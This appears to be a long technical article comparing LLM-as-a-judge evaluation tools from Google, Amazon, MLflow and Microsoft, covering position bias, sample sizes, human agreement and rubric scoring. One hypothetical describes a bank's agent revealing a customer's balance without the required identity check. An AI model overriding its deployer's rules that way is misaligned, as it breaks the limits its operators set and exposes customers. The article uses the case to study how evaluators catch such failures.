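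The result is much worse if the judge always picks the first response when the two are close. If the old model's response always came first, the new model would win only the 20 comparisons it clearly wins. Rajasekar writes in *6 ways to test AI agents with eval engineering*, a post from Google Cloud's developer account, that AutoSxS swaps the order of the answers between evaluations to cancel this bias. Google's documentation of the tool doesn't mention swapping or list a setting for it. Developers can check by saving the responses and rerunning the comparison with the models' labels exchanged. A model that wins 60% of comparisons as model A should win about 60% as model B.

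The confidence score could help to identify ties. For example, a developer might count every verdict with a confidence below 0.6 as half a win for each model. But Google doesn't explain how it calculates the score or say whether verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A developer who has human preferences for some of the rows could test the score by comparing the judge's accuracy at high and low confidence.

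### How many examples a win rate needs

AutoSxS will run on a single row, but Google recommends about 100 and adds that the gains tend to shrink beyond 400. It gives no calculation for either number. The usual formula for sampling error is a good way to test the advice. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* independent rows, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Near a win rate of 50%, this gives:

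| Rows | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many rows. Going from 100 rows to 400 reduces it by almost 5 points, and going from 400 to 1,000 reduces it by less than 2. Google is therefore right about diminishing returns, but the decline is gradual, with no threshold at 400 rows.

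Whether 100 rows are enough depends on the size of the difference the developer needs to detect. A win rate of 55% on 100 rows is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 65%, so the new model could easily be the worse one. On 400 rows the range is 50.1% to 59.9%, which only just excludes a draw. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) compares this kind of analysis to an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and checks whether the difference could be chance. If the new model's true win rate is 55%, such a test has roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting its lead with 100 rows, a one-in-two chance with 400, and an 80% chance with nearly 800. A hundred rows are enough to detect a large improvement or a serious regression, but most updates to a working product probably make a smaller difference.

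The margin also grows when developers split the results by category. The prompts in *LLM Comparator* often had labels such as "email writing" or "coding". If 400 rows are split evenly into eight categories, each has 50 rows and a margin of about 14 points. Related rows also contain less information than the formula assumes. Ten questions about one article are not ten independent tests, because a model that misreads the article may get them all wrong.

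### Checking the judge against people

A larger dataset does nothing about a judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of summary. AutoSxS therefore has an optional check, for which the developer supplies both models' responses and a column with the human choice for each row. Here is a made-up result for 100 rows:

| | People choose A | People choose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
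| Judge chooses B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

AutoSxS reports these four counts as true positives (60), false positives (15), false negatives (10) and true negatives (15). "Positive" means the judge chose model A. Accuracy is raw agreement. Precision is the share of the judge's A verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's A verdicts that the judge agreed with. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

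If the developer had given the two models the opposite labels, the same verdicts would produce quite different figures:

| Measure | Original labels | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 60/75 = 80% | 15/25 = 60% |
| Recall | 60/70 = 86% | 15/30 = 50% |
| F1 | 83% | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Precision, recall and F1 all measure how well the judge recognises wins for whichever model is called A. If A is the current model, F1 is 83%, but people agreed with only 60% of the verdicts in favour of the replacement, which are the ones that would persuade a developer to switch. It is therefore worth using the four counts to calculate the figures for both models. Google Cloud's newer check for judge models calculates F1 for every category before combining the results, so swapping the labels doesn't change the score.

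Accuracy and kappa don't depend on the labels, but a small change in accuracy can come with a large change in kappa. In *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), two judge models compared answers to questions about long texts. When they received retrieved passages instead of no text, their raw agreement rose only from 71.2% to 75.4%, while kappa rose from 0.302 to 0.497.

Google uses the common verbal labels for kappa, so 0.375 counts as "fair". But with 100 rows, the 95% margin of error is about 0.21, so the true value could be from "slight" to "moderate". *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Li, Sigler and Xue, 2024), a tutorial that uses Google's judge templates, applies stricter labels, calling a kappa above 0.6 only "moderate" and reserving "strong" for values above 0.8.

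The check also reports the win rate from human choices next to the judge's. In the example, model A wins 75% of the time according to the judge and 70% according to people. They disagreed on 25 rows, but the gap is only 5 points because 15 of the judge's errors favoured A and 10 favoured B. A gap that small may be acceptable to a developer who only needs to know which model is better, and they can use the human choices to correct the win rate. The 25 disagreements matter more to a developer who wants to read individual verdicts to find bad summaries.

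### Google's claim of human-level performance

Google describes the AutoSxS judge as having "comparable performance to human raters" and states that it benchmarked every supported task on human ratings. But it appears not to have published agreement figures for AutoSxS. The documentation also doesn't identify the judge model, the human raters or the texts they compared. "Comparable" might mean that the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, or only that its win rates are similar to theirs. In the example above, a judge could have similar win rates to people while disagreeing with them on a quarter of the rows.

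*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026) contains the kind of evidence missing here, but for another Google judge, which grades an AI agent's work on questions about maps and satellite data. Three experts rated the same work without knowing the judge's scores or which model had done it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 among the experts, and 0.59, 0.55 and 0.59 when the judge replaced each expert in turn, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. On average, its scores were neither harsher nor more lenient than theirs.

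These results don't transfer to AutoSxS, which has a different task and compares responses instead of scoring them, but they suggest that publishing such a test is feasible. Until Google publishes one for AutoSxS, developers have good reason to run the human-preference check on their own data before relying on its win rates.

### Pairwise evaluation on Google's platform today

Google still offers AutoSxS. Neither Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* nor its wider list of features due for shutdown includes the tool. But it looks neglected. Its examples still use text-bison, a model from before Gemini. In July 2026, Google announced that its evaluation service was generally available in *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, which focused on adaptive rubrics and didn't mention AutoSxS. Rajasekar's post, however, recommends AutoSxS for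 deciding whether to replace one model with another.

Google's newer GenAI Client doesn't support pairwise metrics, so developers who want a tie option, their own criteria or a chat comparison still need the older evaluation module. Google Cloud's *Run an evaluation* describes a separate API for large datasets that also accepts pairwise metrics. The judge for these metrics has to be a Gemini model.

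In the newer client, the usual way to compare two models is to grade each response separately against the same adaptive rubric. Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service overview* suggests comparing the models' overall passing rates. Like other pointwise grading, this avoids position bias but can miss slight differences. If a rubric has three criteria, a response can get only four scores, so two summaries that meet all three will tie even if nearly every reader would prefer one.

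## Built-in judges from Amazon, Microsoft and MLflow

The built-in judges from Amazon, Microsoft and the open-source toolkit MLflow mostly grade each response by itself. All three offer many metrics, each with its own judge prompt, and developers choose metrics by name. The names don't reliably identify a metric, because two vendors can use the same name for different qualities, and Amazon uses some names for two different scales.

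On Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, a developer chooses a judge model and any of eleven built-in metrics. AWS's *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge* lists 21 judges, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. *Built-in metric evaluator prompts for model-as-a-judge evaluation jobs* links to the judges' prompts, so anyone can check what a metric measures.

### A refusal that follows instructions

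AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* contains the prompts for one of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4. For the metric "following instructions", the judge answers "Yes" if the response meets every explicit instruction, "No" if it misses any, and "Not applicable" if the request contains none. Explicit instructions can specify things like length, audience, genre or style. AWS tells the judge to ignore accuracy, writing quality, and whether the response is appropriate or effective. Extra information doesn't count against a response. A purely evasive reply with no partial answer gets a "Yes".

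Suppose a user writes: "Draft an email asking my landlord to repair the boiler, and suggest two dates for a visit." One chatbot replies that it can't help. Another drafts the email with two dates, then adds a paragraph on tenants' rights and some tips for keeping warm. Here is how the two replies should score on Amazon's metric and on Google's five-level scale for instruction following:

| | Refusal | Full answer with extras |
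|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
| Google | 1 out of 5 | 5 out of 5, possibly 4 |

Google's criteria include whether the user would feel understood, so the refusal gets the lowest score. The full answer meets every requirement, though a strict judge might count the unrequested advice as a slight deviation. Amazon's metric gives both replies the same score, and a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect average.

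Amazon's judge gives an even more awkward result for a third reply, in which the chatbot writes a good email but declines to suggest dates because it doesn't know the user's calendar. Amazon tells the judge to grade partial answers by whether they follow the instructions. This one misses an explicit request, so it gets a "No", which is lower than an outright refusal would have scored. On Google's scale, the partial answer should get a 2 or a 3, above the refusal.

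AWS presumably wants to avoid penalising a refusal twice, since Bedrock detects refusals with a separate metric. This makes sense for developers who select both metrics, but those who select only "following instructions" could easily misread it, especially because AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* describes it as measuring "how well" a response respects the directions. Under the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, the judge is supposed to consider only whether the response followed them.

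Chat replies can also be marked "not applicable". A user who writes "I had a terrible day" gives no explicit instruction, so the reply gets no score. An average of 0.9 may therefore cover only a fraction of the conversations in a dataset, so it helps to check how many replies were scored.

### Amazon's other prompts on summaries and chat

The three made-up summaries of the transport plan, each with one fault, show how Amazon divides up quality. The request was for one sentence. If a judge takes the Claude Sonnet 4 prompts literally, the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 should be:

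| Summary | Google's summary template | Following instructions | Faithfulness | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 2 out of 5, possibly 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented cost | 1 out of 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Clumsy | 3 or 4 out of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Google treats an invented fact as the worst fault a summary can have. Amazon's *faithfulness* metric instead measures how much of the response is faithful, with five labels from "none" to "all", regardless of how serious an invention is. A summary with one invented figure is still mostly faithful, so it gets the second-highest label, which scores 0.75. A medical summary with nine correct sentences and one wrong dose would probably get the same score, and a developer who looks only at the average might think that is good.

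For chat, however, Amazon's definition is more sensible than Google's. A response is unfaithful only if it contradicts the context, or if it goes beyond the context when the task implies that the answer must come from there, as in a summary. Otherwise the chatbot may use its own knowledge, even if the judge can't verify the claims. The reply that it is 4 a.m. in Lagos is fully faithful, although Google's chat template would technically treat it as ungrounded. But a confident falsehood that contradicts nothing in the prompt is also fully faithful, and evasive replies without information count as faithful by default.

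*Completeness* measures whether the response has enough information and detail. Without a reference answer, the judge considers whether the response addresses the main request, and may disregard missing minor details. With a reference answer, the judge answers eight questions, including whether a summary covers all the main points. Supplying a reference therefore makes the standard stricter. None of the eight questions mentions the reference, which appears near the end of the prompt without instructions on how to use it.

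The same metric works differently with another judge. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, the completeness prompt is mostly about comparing the response with the reference and finding missing key points. If both leave out a main point of an article, this prompt gives little reason to lower the score, whereas the Claude Sonnet 4 prompt does give grounds to. A developer who switches judges therefore also changes the criteria, and can't attribute a shift in scores to the new model alone.

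*Logical coherence* is narrower than everyday "coherence". Amazon's judge checks for contradictions, false conclusions and skipped steps, and a response that needs no reasoning gets the top score by default. Google's coherence criterion covers organised ideas and clear transitions, so a summary that lists true facts in a confusing order could get full marks on Amazon's criterion and poor marks on Google's. For chat, Amazon's judge should also check for contradictions with earlier turns, but the template has no separate slot for those turns, so the developer has to include them in the prompt.

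None of these metrics catches the clumsy summary's bad grammar. *Helpfulness* might, because one of its twelve factors is whether the response is "sensible, coherent, and clear". The others include solving the task, following instructions, suiting the audience, avoiding unnecessary content and anticipating needs. Helpfulness is the closest of Amazon's metrics to an overall score for a chat reply, and the most likely to separate the two boiler replies. The refusal should get a label near the bottom of the scale. The full answer should do well, but the judge has to decide whether the advice on tenants' rights anticipates a need or is unnecessary.

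### From labels to normalised scores

Amazon's judges answer with labels, which Bedrock converts to numbers. The seven helpfulness labels run from "not helpful at all" (0) to "above and beyond" (6). Bedrock then normalises the numbers so that metrics with different scales can appear in one report. AWS doesn't give the formula alongside the prompts, but dividing by the highest number on the scale fits its examples. A "very helpful" reply has a raw score of 5, which becomes 5/6, or 0.83. The sample report in AWS's *LLM-as-a-judge on Amazon Bedrock Model Evaluation* shows the same score for helpfulness, and 1.00 for correctness, faithfulness and relevance.

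That report isn't enough to conclude that helpfulness is the model's weak point. A reply can get 1.00 for faithfulness by inventing nothing, but it gets 1.00 for helpfulness only if the judge finds it "above and beyond". AWS doesn't define any of the seven labels, so a plain, correct answer to a simple question may never get more than 0.83. Lower scores are better for some metrics, such as harmfulness, where the sample report's 0.00 is the best possible result.

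Bedrock also has separate prompts, with different labels, for systems that retrieve passages from a document collection before answering. In the retrieval prompts in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, helpfulness has six labels instead of seven, with no neutral option, and coherence has three instead of five. If Bedrock normalises both versions the same way, "somewhat helpful" is worth 4/6, or 0.67, for an ordinary model and 3/5, or 0.60, for a retrieval system. A company that added retrieval to its chatbot could therefore see its helpfulness score fall by 0.07 even if its answers got the same labels as before.

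The prompts differ more seriously in how they treat a chatbot's reply that wrongly says the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. When the Claude Sonnet 4 judge has a reference, its prompt tells it to rate that reply as incomplete. The retrieval prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 treat the reply as complete "regardless of whether that is true or not". A retrieval system that often makes this mistake would still score well on completeness, so its developers also need to check correctness.

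### A reference answer that isn't there

The correctness metric for Claude Sonnet 4 has a clear error. When the developer supplies no reference answer, AWS still tells the judge that a correct response "should contain the same semantic information as the reference response", even though the template has slots only for the question and the response.

Without a reference answer, a capable judge will probably rely on its own knowledge. Another could treat the question as the reference, or mark an answer as only partially correct because it can't confirm a match. For a summary, a judge might use the source text in the question as the reference. If it then required "the same semantic information", it would penalise the summary for leaving things out. AWS has not corrected the error in the newer prompts for Claude Opus 4.5. Its retrieval prompt for the same judge avoids the problem by having the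 judge assess whether the response is correct and accurate, based on the retrieved passages.

AWS advertises "human-like evaluation quality" for its judges, but an instruction like this one would confuse human raters too. The safest fix is to supply reference answers. Developers who don't have any can write a custom metric, which Bedrock also supports, that asks directly whether the response is correct.

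### MLflow's summary judge

MLflow has a judge for summaries that answers "yes" or "no". According to MLflow's source code, the summary must be factually correct, make no assumptions beyond the source text, and cover that text reasonably well. MLflow's *Built-in LLM Judges* requires summaries to be faithful, comprehensive, concise and clear. The single verdict therefore covers four qualities, several of which Amazon would report separately.

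Every summary gets a yes-or-no verdict, whereas Google's rubric has no score for a summary with only one minor fault. But the judge has to decide how much coverage is reasonable, and a "no" could mean anything from a fabricated death toll to an extra sentence. Developers need the judge's written rationale to know what was wrong.

The summary with the invented cost should fail, and the clumsy one might fail for lack of clarity. The two-sentence summary could well pass, because in MLflow's example the developer gives the judge only the source text and the summary, not the user's request for one sentence. To catch the extra sentence, the developer would have to include the full request in the input or check the length separately.

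This summary could therefore get 0 for following instructions on Amazon, 2 out of 5 from Google and a "yes" from MLflow, even if all three used the same judge model.

### Grading a whole conversation

Most of the judges so far grade one reply. MLflow also has judges for whole conversations, which it calls sessions. The chatbot's developer attaches a session ID to the record of each exchange, MLflow groups the records by ID, and the judge receives the conversation in order. Three of these judges cover different kinds of failure:

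- **Conversation completeness** returns "yes" if the chatbot has fully addressed all the user's requests by the end.
- **User frustration** returns "none", "resolved" if the user became frustrated but left satisfied, or "unresolved" if they were still frustrated at the end.
- **Knowledge retention** returns "no" if any reply forgets, contradicts or distorts something the user said earlier.

Suppose a user asks for dinner ideas and mentions a peanut allergy, and three turns later the chatbot suggests noodles in peanut sauce. The user complains, the chatbot apologises and suggests a risotto, and the user thanks it. A judge that grades only the last reply would be grading a good suggestion. Over the whole session, the verdicts should be "yes" for completeness, "resolved" for frustration and "no" for knowledge retention. All three are reasonable, but only the last would alert the developer to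 a potentially dangerous mistake.

Unusually, the knowledge retention judge assesses each reply in light of the conversation so far and fails the whole session if any reply fails. That makes sense for facts like allergies, but it also makes long conversations more likely to fail. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, and these errors are independent, it will fail about 18% of flawless ten-turn conversations and 33% of flawless twenty-turn ones. The rationale lists the verdict for each turn, so a developer can instead calculate the share of replies that failed.

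The other two judges reach a single verdict on the session, so 500 replies in ten-turn conversations give only 50 verdicts.

A frustration judge also depends on what users write. A user who gives up and leaves without complaining may show no sign of frustration, though a conversation completeness judge might still flag the unanswered question. A correct answer can also frustrate a user, such as one saying that a refund deadline has passed.

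MLflow's *Multi-turn Evaluation & Simulation* demonstrates two of these judges on a customer-support chatbot. MLflow's maintainers had a language model play the users, including a frustrated developer told to grow impatient at vague answers. After they rewrote the chatbot's instructions, completeness rose by 50% and frustration fell by 75%. This method is useful for finding faults before release, but the result may not carry over to real customers because language models played both the customers and the judge. The demonstration also doesn't establish whether people would agree with the judges' verdicts on whole conversations.

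MLflow still labels its conversation judges experimental. The judge model can also vary between installations. MLflow's *Evaluate Conversations* lists OpenAI as the default provider for the open-source version. Databricks, a data company, offers MLflow as a managed service, and its *Built-in LLM judges* describes judges with the same names, but these run on models hosted by Databricks. Scores from the two versions are easier to compare if teams set the judge model explicitly where they can.

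### Microsoft's evaluators

Microsoft calls its judges evaluators and supplies them with Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It defines coherence as the "logical consistency and flow" of a response, which combines Amazon's emphasis on logic with Google's on organisation. Its fluency evaluator covers natural language and readability. MLflow's fluency judge also checks grammar and natural flow, so a badly connected paragraph might score lower for coherence on one platform and for fluency on another.

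Two other evaluators are mainly for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Intent resolution* is about what the user wanted, and *task adherence* is about the rules the agent has to follow. Suppose a bank tells its agent never to reveal a balance without checking the customer's identity, and the agent gives a customer the balance they asked for without checking. The agent should pass intent resolution because it did what the customer wanted, but fail task adherence because it broke the bank's rule. The examples for Amazon's "following instructions" are all requests about content and form, such as a summary in one sentence, rather than rules like the bank's.

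According to Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, the intent resolution evaluator gives a score from 1 to 5 and then a pass or fail, with a threshold of 3 in the example. The task adherence evaluator gives only a pass or fail. Both are in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend them for production use.

The definition of intent resolution is less settled than the scale. Microsoft describes it in one place as whether the agent correctly *identifies* the user's intent, and in another as whether it identifies and *addresses* that intent. If the bank's agent understands the request for a balance but correctly refuses it, the agent should pass under the first definition, but a judge using the second could fail it for not giving the customer what they wanted.

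### Microsoft's study of its own evaluators

Intent resolution also caused the most trouble when Microsoft tested its evaluators. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, reported a study of four of them: intent resolution, task adherence, relevance and tool call accuracy, which measures whether an agent uses its tools correctly. The study didn't include coherence or fluency.

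The researchers generated 600 artificial conversations totaling 3,378 turns about topics such as the weather and distances between cities. They varied the agent's instructions to make it excellent, average or bad, and had the simulated users speak either clearly or vaguely. Five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families served as judges, and seven human experts rated conversations with the same rubrics.

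The researchers first ran the intent resolution evaluator 100 times on one identical input. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The scores still varied:

| Judge | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 4.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 3.52 |
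| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4.10 |

For every judge except GPT-4o-mini, two runs chosen at random would give the same score only about half the time. Average scores also differed by more than a point between judges. But this input seems to have been unusually hard, since the scores of the other four judges have a variance between 0.24 and 0.32, compared with 0.09 for the evaluator overall. A threshold of 3 would hide the variation, because all 500 runs would pass. On an input whose scores varied between 2 and 3, the same threshold would pass some runs and fail others.

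The experts agreed with each other on 60–70% of scores from 1 to 5 and on 89–93% of pass-or-fail verdicts. For relevance and tool call accuracy, the best judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, although kaiqi doesn't give the figures. For intent resolution, the best judges agreed with the experts less often than that. The post gives their agreement as 58.7% on the five-point scale and 75.6% on pass or fail, but its table lists these numbers as agreement between judge models. Agreement with people was lower, at 66.0% on pass or fail.

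Microsoft then revised the evaluator, which improved most of the figures:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail agreement with people | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Pass-or-fail agreement between judge models | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Variance across repeated runs | 0.091 | 0.061 |

The second version is better, but it errs in the opposite direction. If "positive" means a pass, the figures imply that people passed about half of the responses, version 1 passed about two-thirds, and version 2 passed fewer than two-fifths. A team that upgraded the evaluator mid-project could see its pass rate fall sharply without any change in its agent. The same figures give a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.3 for the first version and 0.5 for the second.

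With version 2, the judges agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, almost as often as the experts did. They agreed with the experts only 75.7% of the time, so the judges must have shared some mistakes.

The study's exact numbers may not apply to current evaluators. The conversations covered a narrow subject, all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Microsoft now recommends GPT-5-mini as the judge for complex evaluations. Microsoft has also changed some of the scales. According to its current documentation, tool call accuracy, which was mainly pass or fail in the study, now has a five-point scale, and task adherence, which typically had five points, is now pass or fail.

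### Repeatable scores and agreement with people

Among Microsoft's four evaluators, those with steadier scores also agreed more with people. From this, kaiqi concludes that if the prompt is unambiguous and the judge is consistent, developers can limit human ratings to a small, carefully chosen set, which would save a lot of money.

A second study, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), shows why consistency can mislead. It tested two small open models as judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which can run on a developer's own computer. Each judge scored 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. It scored every answer three times from 0 to 100 with the same rubric, and nine people scored the answers independently.

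| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama gave the same score more often when asked again, but its scores matched people's less closely. The difference between the two correlations could be chance, because their margins of error overlap widely, but the gap in average error is much clearer. Llama consistently scored too high, by 23 points on average, and asking it again would produce almost the same inflated scores.

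Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain the result, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for scores out of 100. Answer length didn't explain it either, since controlling for length barely changed the correlations. The two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, much as Microsoft's judges did.

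Agreement also varied widely by task. Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen. On instruction following, the correlations were 0.462 for Llama and 0.154 for Qwen. Qwen's scores on that task were closer to the human ones, with an average error of 16.4 points compared with Llama's 24.6, but they gave little indication of which answers people preferred. These figures are rough because each task had only 60 answers.

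Tiwari's judges are weak by current standards, and so is the model that wrote the answers, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A stronger judge would probably agree with people more. The study still shows that a score can be repeatable without being sound.

The two studies are compatible. A vague prompt makes a judge uncertain, so its scores vary and differ from people's. Clarifying the prompt can reduce both problems, as Microsoft's revision did. But a judge can also confidently apply the wrong standard. Amazon's rule on refusals is unambiguous, so a good judge should answer "Yes" to the boiler refusal every time, even though most users would disagree.

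Repeatability is therefore most useful as a first test. A developer can run a judge five times on 50 responses for very little money. If the scores vary a lot, the prompt probably needs work before anyone pays for human ratings. If they barely vary, one call per response is enough, but the developer still needs human ratings to check whether the scores are right.

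## Google's adaptive rubrics, which write new criteria for each prompt

Adaptive rubrics replace the fixed criteria of Google's older templates with pass-or-fail criteria written for each prompt. Google developed them with researchers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

### From a request to a passing rate

In the first stage, a model writes a list of specific, testable criteria from the request alone, without seeing a response. For a chat, the developer supplies the conversation history and the latest message, according to Google Cloud's *Method*, the technical reference for this step. In the second stage, the judge passes or fails each criterion and gives a reason. The score is the share of criteria that pass.

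Google Cloud illustrates this with a request for a four-sentence, optimistic summary of an article about renewable energy. The model might write three criteria: the response is a summary of the article, it has exactly four sentences, and its tone is optimistic. The sample response has four sentences, but the last one mentions problems with the electricity grid, so it fails the tone criterion and scores 66.7%. A developer can see which criterion failed, which a single score of 3 out of 5 wouldn't show.

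Three of Google's adaptive metrics cover most chat, summary and instruction-following work. *General quality*, the recommended starting point, can cover instructions, format, tone and style, depending on the prompt. *Instruction following* covers only the prompt's instructions and constraints. *Multi-turn general quality* assesses a reply in the context of the conversation before it.

### Where the six calls go

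Google Cloud lists six calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash for each of these metrics but doesn't explain how many write the rubric and how many judge the response. Other entries in the list suggest that one call writes the rubric and five judge the response. The metric for the quality of an agent's final response uses one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the rubric, plus five to Flash. A similar metric that accepts only ready-made rubrics uses just the five Flash calls.

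The five calls are probably five complete rounds of judging, perhaps with a majority vote on each criterion. They are unlikely to be one call per criterion, because the number stays at five however long the rubric is. A metric that only checks whether an agent's answer matches a reference also takes five calls, although it reaches only one verdict.

Developers who configure their own runs can choose one model to write the rubric and another to judge the responses, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. Grading 500 responses with the ready-made metrics takes 3,000 calls.

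### A request with five constraints

Take the earlier request for three vegetarian dinners in a table, without nuts, and add that each must be ready within 30 minutes. Response A still has cashews in one dish, and Response B still offers only two dinners, in a plain list. Both keep to the time limit. A straightforward rubric would produce these verdicts:

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
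| Suggests exactly three dinners | Pass | Fail |
| Every dinner is vegetarian | Pass | Pass |
| Presents the dinners in a table | Pass | Fail |
| No dinner contains nuts | Fail | Pass |
| Every dinner takes 30 minutes or less | Pass | Pass |
| **Passing rate** | **80%** | **60%** |

Response A wins because the passing rate gives a missing table the same weight as a dangerous ingredient. This is the wrong result if the user has a nut allergy. Google Cloud's *Rubric* shows that Google's data format allows each criterion an importance label of high, medium or low, but the documented score is still the unweighted passing rate.

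A developer can calculate a weighted score from the verdicts instead. If the ban on nuts counts five times as much as each other criterion, Response A scores 4/9, or 44%, and Response B scores 7/9, or 78%. It may be simpler to reject any response that breaks a critical rule, whatever its passing rate.

The score also depends on how finely the model divides the request. If it checked each of the three dinners for nuts separately, there would be seven criteria, and Response A would fail one and get 86% for the same text.

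A more serious problem is that the rubric can leave out what matters most. A third response could meet all five constraints and score 100% even if one recipe calls for simmering dried kidney beans for 20 minutes, which can leave them toxic. The general quality metric might include a criterion about safe cooking, but the model would have to write it before there were any recipes to check. Google's renewable-energy example has a similar gap, since none of its three criteria mentions accuracy. Replacing the sentence about the grid with a made-up claim praising solar power could raise the score to 100%, unless the judge decides that an inaccurate summary doesn't count as a summary.

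Pass rates for different requests aren't comparable either. A request for a short poem might produce three criteria that almost any response meets, while a legal question might produce ten hard ones. A chatbot that meets 90% of the criteria on poems and 70% on legal questions isn't necessarily better at poems.

Averages have the same weakness, and they can be calculated in more than one way. If one response meets both of its criteria and another meets five of its ten, the mean of the two pass rates is 75%. Pooling all twelve criteria gives 7/12, or 58%, because the longer rubric then counts for more. Google Cloud suggests a fixed rubric for developers who need a consistent benchmark across all prompts.

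### Saving and editing a rubric

If a developer tests two models at different times and generates a new rubric each time, the scores can differ simply because the criteria changed. Saving the rubric avoids this, because every model's response to a given prompt is judged against the same criteria. In the process Google Cloud describes, the developer generates the criteria and stores them under a name, collects the model's responses, and then judges those responses against the stored criteria.

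People can also correct a saved rubric. Google describes the generated criteria as suggestions for review. For the dinner request, a reviewer could add a criterion for safe cooking or remove one that repeats another. They could also decide whether a dinner that takes 30 minutes plus an hour of soaking meets the time limit.

Reviewing saved rubrics doesn't change the equal weights or make scores on different requests comparable. It is also slow, because six criteria for each of 500 prompts means 3,000 criteria to read. In live traffic, most requests are new and have no saved rubric to review.

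Guidelines are more practical in that case. The general quality metric accepts guidelines in plain language, such as a ban on financial advice, and the model writes criteria for them alongside its usual ones. A recipe service could require every response to account for any allergy the user has mentioned. Google recommends trying guidelines before writing a custom fixed rubric.

A rubric written for the fifth reply in one conversation may not suit another that has gone differently. If allergies have already come up in one chat but not the other, for example, a good fifth reply may differ between them. To reuse the rubric fairly, the developer has to give every model the same first four exchanges.

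### The grounding metric for summaries

A model that writes criteria for a summary can list the article's main points, because the article is part of the prompt. But it can't foresee every invented fact that a summary might contain. Google checks for these with a separate *grounding* metric, which uses a fixed rubric and a single judge call.

The judge gives each sentence of the response one of four labels:

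- **Supported:** the context backs up the sentence.
- **Unsupported:** the context does not back it up.
- **Contradictory:** the context shows it to be false.
- **No_rad:** the sentence needs no source, as with a greeting, opinion, question or disclaimer.

A response scores 0 if any sentence is labeled unsupported or contradictory. Otherwise, its score is the number of supported and no_rad sentences divided by the total number of sentences. This is always 1, because those are the only two labels left. Google gives the range as 0–1, but the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

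The older groundedness template also returns 0 or 1, but with the newer metric the judge labels each sentence and gives a reason, so a developer can find the sentence that caused a failure. Of the three transport summaries, the one with the invented cost gets 0, and the two-sentence and clumsy ones get 1.

The metric is strict with longer summaries. The medical summary with nine correct sentences and one wrong dose would probably get 0.75 for faithfulness on Amazon's scale, but it gets 0 here. That is sensible for a medical summary, though perhaps too harsh for meeting notes. Google's *hallucination* metric for agents uses nearly the same labels but reports the share of acceptable sentences, which would be 0.9. Developers who want a graded score for summaries can calculate the same share from the grounding labels.

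As with MLflow's knowledge retention judge, the judge's mistakes add up over a long response. If it wrongly flags 1% of good sentences, independently, it will fail about 26% of flawless thirty-sentence summaries.

A summary can get a grounding score of 1 and still omit the article's main point, because the judge checks only the sentences that are there. Even a reply that says only "I can't summarise this article" would probably get 1, since a disclaimer needs no source. The metric therefore works best alongside one that checks whether the summary covers the article's content.

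### Separate questions and agreement with people

Scoring a response by the share of requirements it meets is an older idea. *InFoBench* (2024), a test of how well models follow complex instructions, introduced it as the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. The method breaks an instruction into simple constraints and assesses each one separately, which *StructFlowBench* (2025) describes as a more granular way to score. Response A to the dinner request would also get 0.8 with this method. But a more detailed score isn't necessarily closer to human judgment.

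*MultiChallenge* (2025) measured that directly for chat. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), the test has 273 conversations with an average of five turns and about 1,230 words. They fall into four groups:

| What the final reply requires | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Remembering and using earlier information | 113 |
| Keeping to an earlier instruction | 69 |
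| Editing earlier work reliably | 41 |
| Staying consistent with its own earlier replies | 50 |

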